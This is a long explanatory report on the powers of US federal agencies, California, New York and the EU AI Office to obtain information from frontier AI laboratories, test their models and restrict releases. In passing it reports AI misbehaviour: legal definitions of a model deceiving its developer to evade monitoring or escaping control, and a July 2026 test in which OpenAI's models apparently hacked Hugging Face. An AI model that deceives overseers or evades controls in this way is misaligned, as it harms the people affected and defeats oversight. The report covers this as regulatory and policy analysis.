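On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it offered them only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

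The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. In the view of the think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, OpenAI agreed to the request knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. Lutnick's own wording supports the licensing argument. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

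The administration's order rules out licensing and sets no penalty for companies that stay away, so a company can still refuse in principle. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one person familiar with the discussions said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". But a company that could suddenly lose its main product has a strong reason to want the government's favor.

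"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. The company had a product ready, the government asked it to hold back, and it waited 12 days for permission. It is less clear whether this has become the rule. The public record contains two cases from a single month, and because the framework is secret, it is impossible to tell how many later models the government has delayed or whether any company has refused a request. The messages about trusted partners show that officials kept clearing early users until at least mid-September, but they do not show that officials delayed a release.

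An ordinary licensing system would have published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Companies have none of these here, which worries people who accept that the government sometimes has to stop a model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

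The lack of a statute is also a problem for the government, because if a laboratory refused to wait, officials would have to either back down or defend a doubtful reading of export law in court. The arrangement has worked so far because the companies preferred to cooperate.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents a laboratory from sharing a model with foreign governments. If it does, the British testers who examined Fable's safeguards before its launch could lose that kind of access. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces should count as one person's view.

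### Older powers to demand information

Export controls can block the export of a model, but other federal powers are better suited to obtaining information about it.

The **Defense Production Act**, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, lets the president demand reports, require companies to keep records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Deliberate refusal is a crime. The Commerce Department regularly uses the act to conduct compulsory surveys of industries such as chipmaking and shipbuilding. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used it to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report their safety test results.

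Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the survey of laboratories under the Defense Production Act but left the act in place, so a president could revive the survey without a new law. This is probably the strongest power the federal government already has to demand information from laboratories. The questions must relate to national defence, however, and a company could argue that a general inquiry into, for example, whether models deceive their users does not. The act gives no explicit power to test a model or to hold back a release on safety grounds, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

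The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked how the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers worked, including what influence and access the investors got. The companies had 45 days to respond, and FTC staff published a report a year later.

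The Federal Trade Commission can use section 6(b) orders to obtain contracts and internal documents that no company would publish. But its job is to protect competition and consumers, so it is better placed to ask about a misleading safety claim than about a foreign state's theft of model weights. It may not publish trade secrets, and a 6(b) study ends with a report that does not require a laboratory to change its models. If another study took as long as the 2024 one, laboratories could release several generations of models before the public learned anything.

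**Securities disclosure.** The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 require companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about anything important enough to affect a decision to buy or sell. Since December 2023, these companies have generally had four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding that it is material. Microsoft used this procedure in January 2024 to disclose that state-backed hackers had got into the email accounts of some of its senior leaders.

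These duties already applied to Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. They now also apply to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. False statements can lead to fines and lawsuits, so a securities filing deserves more trust than a blog post. But what a company must disclose depends on whether investors would care. A laboratory might discover that a model can help make a weapon, fix the safeguards and reasonably conclude that the episode would not move the share price. Private companies have far fewer such duties.

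**Congressional subpoenas.** Congressional committees can compel witnesses to testify and companies to produce documents. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress needs it to legislate. In February 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for their communications with the government about moderating online content.

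A congressional committee could also demand a laboratory's unpublished test results. Unlike the agencies, it does not answer to the president, so it could ask what the White House has told the laboratories under the secret framework. The obstacle is mostly political, because the majority party controls subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president from its own party. Several senators wrote to the administration about the framework in the summer of 2026, but the administration does not have to answer a letter. Even a subpoena can take months to enforce if the recipient resists, because the committee has to ask prosecutors or a court for help.

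### Pressure through government contracts

The government is also a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs national security agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is reliable, steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency could ask a supplier to prove this with test results and documents, and refuse to buy if it did not. These would be ordinary contract terms, so they would bind only companies that want the contract and cover only what those companies sell to the government.

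In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over work on classified systems. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. Procurement law allows this designation so that the military can exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the action against Anthropic.

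The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

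The majority's reasoning could apply to any laboratory that runs or updates its own models, as nearly all do. That gives the Pentagon considerable leverage, at least over companies that want its business. But the designation does not require Anthropic to disclose test results or change a model, and it did not make the company more open to inspection. It arose from a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted to place on the government.

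The episode also made it easier to suspect that officials had issued the export order out of spite. When the Commerce Department acted in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and said that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Neither fact proves spite, since Amazon's report was real and had reached officials only days after the launch. But outsiders could not rule it out, because both the evidence and the rules were secret.

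The dispute also seems to have reduced the government's own access. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov headline that appears beside Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to review.

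## What must laboratories report to California and New York?

Congress has never passed a law requiring laboratories to report on their models, but three states have. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's law and most of a similar one in Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The California and New York laws require the largest laboratories to publish safety rules, follow them and report a narrow class of incidents. Neither law lets state officials test a model, enter a laboratory or stop a release.

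### Who is covered in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. That bill would have required safety testing, annual audits and a way to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators reacted to the controversy over SB 1047 by writing bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability.

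GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text of California's law. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", the covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

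Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's clause on fines covers only large developers, so a smaller one would face no fine under that law for failing to report an incident. This gap is odd because a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it earns enough to count as a large developer.

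A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

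### What a laboratory must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has a dangerous ability, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but it requires the company to follow its own framework, so the state can now enforce promises that were once voluntary.

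The drawback is that a company can protect itself by promising little. It can also loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would harm security. It must describe and justify these redactions where it can and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not give any official the right to see it.

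A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish such a report. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They give the state some view of internal deployment, although the company decides how thorough the assessments are.

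### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
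- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

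These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer outside the safety team could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but not to report conduct that is dangerous but legal. Such conduct is a real possibility when companies write their own safety rules.

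Only the Attorney General can sue for fines, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The stricter original version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and let the state's homeland security division and Attorney General see unredacted safety documents, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. But it covered fewer models than the amended one, applying only to those whose computation had cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

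Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 dropped the audit and the access to unredacted documents, and replaced most of the rest with California's text. The two states now use the same thresholds for computation and revenue, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a Californian laboratory with customers in New York has to comply.

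The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, differs from SB 53 on these points:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
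| Schedule for internal-use summaries | every three months, or as the laboratory reasonably decides | every three months, or as the office agrees |
| Power to add reporting duties | no | yes |
| Registration | none | statement naming major owners and contacts, renewed every two years |
| Who pays for supervision | the state | large developers, in shares |
| Whistleblower section | yes | no |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
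| First public summary of incidents | from January 2027 | from January 2028 |

The wording also differs slightly. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. New York's wording would be more useful to a regulator who wanted fuller documents.

New York's power to make rules may matter more than the shorter deadline that has drawn attention. The office can require further reports, such as on what a company did after an incident, without going back to the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. California has no comparable regulator.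 Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of a dedicated regulator and of compulsory audits among the main gaps in SB 53.

### Stolen weights: an example

Suppose that on Monday, February 1, 2027, when both laws are in force, a large laboratory with customers in both states discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model.

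Both laws count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a laboratory doesn't have to tell either state about a theft that has hurt nobody. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply to such a theft either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. The laboratory's own framework might still commit it to telling the authorities, and securities law might require it to tell investors if its shares trade publicly.

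Now suppose that the thieves use the model on Wednesday to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The laboratory learns this at noon on Thursday, February 4. The deadlines would then be:

- noon on Friday, February 5, to tell the police or another suitable authority, if more people are in imminent danger
- noon on Sunday, February 7, to report to the office in New York
- Friday, February 19, to report to California's Office of Emergency Services

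California's office must review the report and may send it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to the company's trade secrets and security. The Attorney General could sue if the laboratory reported late or had broken its own published rules for protecting model weights. New York has much the same options.

Neither state could order the laboratory to take the model offline or to let inspectors investigate how the thieves got the weights. The public might never learn which laboratory it was, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymous summaries.

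### The first year in California

It is hard to judge how well private reporting to California has worked. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and the reports on internal use stay confidential, so outsiders can check only what companies post on their websites.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, recommends building more capacity to evaluate models, making sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The field is small, and one of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services while another has gone to Anthropic.

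As written, SB 53 gives California little power to verify companies' claims. Officials can compare a laboratory's published report with its framework and notice omissions, but the law gives them no way to demand the underlying test results or run their own tests.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made such a comparison in September 2026. OpenAI says in its framework, published in May, that it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of their tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

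OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published assessments of the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The complaint looks plausible, since anyone can check that the reports omit the tiers. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have failed to publish a required summary, and if it never assigned them, it may have broken its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue over this, and the penalties for three violations would total at most $3 million.

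California said that the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test in July 2026, did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident clearly do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth is harder to rule out, because it depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke deception, and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. The office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

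California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack anyway. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on November 16 that the suit alleges OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack. The lawsuit is about safeguards, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a duty to report. No court appears to have imposed a fine under SB 53 by early December 2026.

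### Audits and the next round of state laws

Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have independent audits. The requirement starts in 2028, which gives auditors time to build expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the rest of SB 315 as nearly identical to the other two laws. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

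California has since passed two laws about auditors, though neither requires a laboratory to hire one. SB 813 sets up state-approved verification organisations that companies may use, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to speed up this work and propose stronger measures.

Under the proposals that the Governor of California released on November 18, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving each company to write its own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

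When the new legislative session opened in December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which addresses part of this. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency. Legislators can't advance it until January. Most California laws take effect the January after they pass, so AB 1 might not apply before 2028 unless two thirds of the legislature vote to treat it as urgent.

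### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

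An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and a conflict with federal law is hard to find when Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The department could argue that SB 53 burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak, but the outcome is hard to predict. In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) still described a challenge to the state laws as a possibility.

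The White House has also asked Congress for a statute that would override state laws on AI development. The closest proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft as of early December 2026, and that it could conflict with some of the testing requirements now proposed in California.

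New York and Illinois largely copied California's rules for frontier models, so companies have so far not faced the different rules in every state that supporters of preemption worry about. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach, under the name "reverse federalism", as a route to a national standard. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many laboratories to follow the strictest common rule wherever they operate.

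The objection is weak against the reporting duties already in force, though it could become stronger once Illinois requires audits, New York starts writing its own rules and California sets safety standards. A federal law that ended the existing duties without replacing them would save the laboratories little work, since they would still have to assess the same risks for their own purposes, and it would leave the states with less information.

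## What can the EU's AI Office demand, test and order?

The AI Office has most of the formal powers that American officials lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand a laboratory's documents, test its models with as much access as its own staff have, order a model off the European market and fine a company that refuses to cooperate. By early December 2026 it had sent laboratories several sets of questions, but there was no public sign that it had ordered a test or fined anyone.

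The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They cover OpenAI and Anthropic as fully as Mistral, the leading French laboratory.

### What laboratories owe

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, every provider of a general-purpose model must write and update technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation, which the AI Office gets only on request, covers matters such as how the company trained the model and how much computation it used.

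A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has further duties:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the computation threshold or will meet it
- test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on

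Notification may be the most useful of these for early warning, because a company should often know before training starts, possibly months before release, that a model will cross the threshold. None of the American state laws gives officials notice that early.

Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This extra time matters little for the leading laboratories, because they have replaced nearly all of their leading models since then.

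### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

The Act describes the systemic-risk duties in a few lines and does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" means. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, provides such details. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

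A laboratory that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework stating which risks it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It then tests the model for four dangers: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find anyone qualified. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. In some circumstances the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later.

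The AI Office receives the framework and the report without redactions for trade secrets. Californian officials have no right to see unredacted versions.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
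| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

In the earlier example, a laboratory discovers on Monday, February 1, 2027 that someone has copied its best model's weights. It does not have to tell California or New York unless the theft leads to death or injury. If it has signed the Code's safety chapter, it has committed to telling the AI Office by Saturday, February 6, even if the thieves never use the model. A company that has not signed could more easily argue that it need not report the theft, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm and disruption of critical infrastructure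 but does not mention stolen weights.

### Who signed it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 did not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba.

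Meta still has all the duties in the Act, but must show in some other way that it meets them. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other companies should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. When the AI Office sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments a company made under the Code.

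Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from enforcement, since it creates no legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. A company that breaks a promise in the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act either. The AI Office would have to show that the company failed in the underlying duty, for example by reporting an incident so late that the delay was "undue".

### Demanding information: Articles 88 to 91

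Article 88 gives the Commission sole authority to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office. A laboratory therefore deals with one regulator for these duties. Christoph contrasts this with European data protection law, where enforcement falls to authorities in 27 countries, some of them slow and under-resourced.

Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether companies comply, and businesses that build products on a model can complain to it about the model's provider. These businesses may notice problems that a regulator would miss, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category but has not yet been placed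 in it. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. If the scientific panel needs information for its work, it can ask the Commission to send a request. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

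An AI Office official who doubts a laboratory's published test results can require the laboratory to supply the underlying data, which officials in California cannot do. Knowing what to ask for is difficult, because officials can't request a document by name if they have never heard of it.

### Testing a model: Article 92

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to check compliance when the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Developers are not generally required to submit each new model for approval before release.

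The Act mentions access through an API, the interface through which other software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs, and through other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on July 20, 2026, is much more explicit. A request may include:

- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running
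- every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and possibly more

This is white-box access in the fullest sense, which CAISI did not have to the American models in its report on GLM-5.2.

Two of the regulation's less conspicuous provisions could matter a great deal in a real test. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed. Otherwise, a company could formally comply by providing an interface too slow for a serious evaluation, which may need many thousands of attempts. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, which the company could otherwise use to learn the regulator's questions and train its next model on them.

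The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must judge their independence by looking at shared ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The laboratory can object to an expert only for failing the legal criteria, and the Commission decides whether the objection is valid.

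Before it asks for access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Office can skip this step, so a company can't delay an evaluation by insisting on it.

### Ordering a change or a withdrawal: Articles 93 and 94

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request faces a fine.

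The power to demand compliance refers to Article 53, which contains the documentation and copyright duties, and Article 54, which requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. It omits Article 55, which contains most of the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office learned from a company's documents that the company was protecting its weights badly, the office would apparently have to either evaluate the model before ordering better protection or threaten a fine or a withdrawal.

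A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way without a finding that they broke the rules.

The July regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to stop a release, but it may be vulnerable in court. The Commission wrote the regulation itself, based on two articles that authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and fines but don't mention interim bans. A laboratory could argue that the legislators never gave the Commission this power.

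Article 94 gives companies procedural rights taken from EU product-safety law. These rights include knowing the reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, responding before it takes effect.

All these orders concern the EU market. A laboratory that withdrew a model from Europe could still sell it in the United States and use it internally to develop its next model. An order to recall an open-weight model would achieve little once people had downloaded it.

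### Fines: Article 101

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or 15 million euros if that is higher. For a provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros:

0.03 × €20,000,000,000 = €600,000,000

The maximum fine for that provider is therefore 600 million euros, several hundred times the $1 million that California can impose for a violation of SB 53. The fixed 15 million euros is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros.

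A company can face this maximum fine without having built a dangerous model. Ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer and refusing access for an evaluation are separate grounds for a fine. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini makes this point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for such refusals, but Article 101 sets a single limit of 3% for every ground. Without this provision, a laboratory with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to stay silent.

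Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a laboratory's turnover rose from 5 billion euros to 20 billion in a year, a fine imposed during the second year could not exceed 150 million euros.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and send it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends in court.

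### Can officials enter a laboratory?

The Act as amended gives the AI Office no right to enter premises to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 cover information, technical access and corrective measures. A request for access to a company's hosting infrastructure might in practice require someone to visit a data centre, but neither the Act nor the July regulation provides for a search.

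The AI Office does have a right of entry in cases involving some AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026 and added Article 75a. This article allows officials to enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can call on the police if the company obstructs them, and they need a judge's permission where national law requires it.

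This power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's offices in Dublin if it suspected that ChatGPT broke the Act's rules for AI systems, such as the bans on certain uses or the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It could not use this power to find out whether OpenAI had properly tested whether a model could help someone make bioweapons, because that duty comes under the Act's rules for models.

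The separation may be less strict in practice. Officials can use what they collect in an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but that regulation also contains the rules on models. A document found during an inspection of a chatbot might therefore lead to a case about the model, though the company would probably contest this in court.

In any case, the power applies only inside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their training and research in the United States, so an inspector in Dublin would mainly find lawyers, sales staff and any records accessible from there.

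### What else the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, and it left Articles 53, 55, 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged.

The main change for the AI Office was more work. It became the only authority supervising most AI systems that companies build using their own models, as well as AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities had expected to share much of this supervision. Exceptions remain, including for police, border control, courts and some financial services.

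The AI Office also gained some tools for these systems that it lacks for models. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies, and recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties for model providers but sets no rate. The AI Office therefore has stronger tools for investigating a chatbot than for investigating the frontier model inside it, even though the law treats the model as the source of systemic risk.

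The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal act. The Commission now only assesses whether the Code of Practice is adequate and publishes its assessment. This makes it harder to impose the Code's deadlines on a company such as Meta that never accepted them.

Finally, the Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", without naming a sum.

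### Dialogue before August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risk assessments and safeguards with a company and suggest improvements. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" that it would keep using after August 2026. It would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

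The dialogues are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they achieved. The companies apparently did not always cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports, without giving names, that an official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data. According to The Next Web, the EU also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. The AI Office could not compel access at the time, but the same refusal today could lead to a fine.

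### The first formal requests

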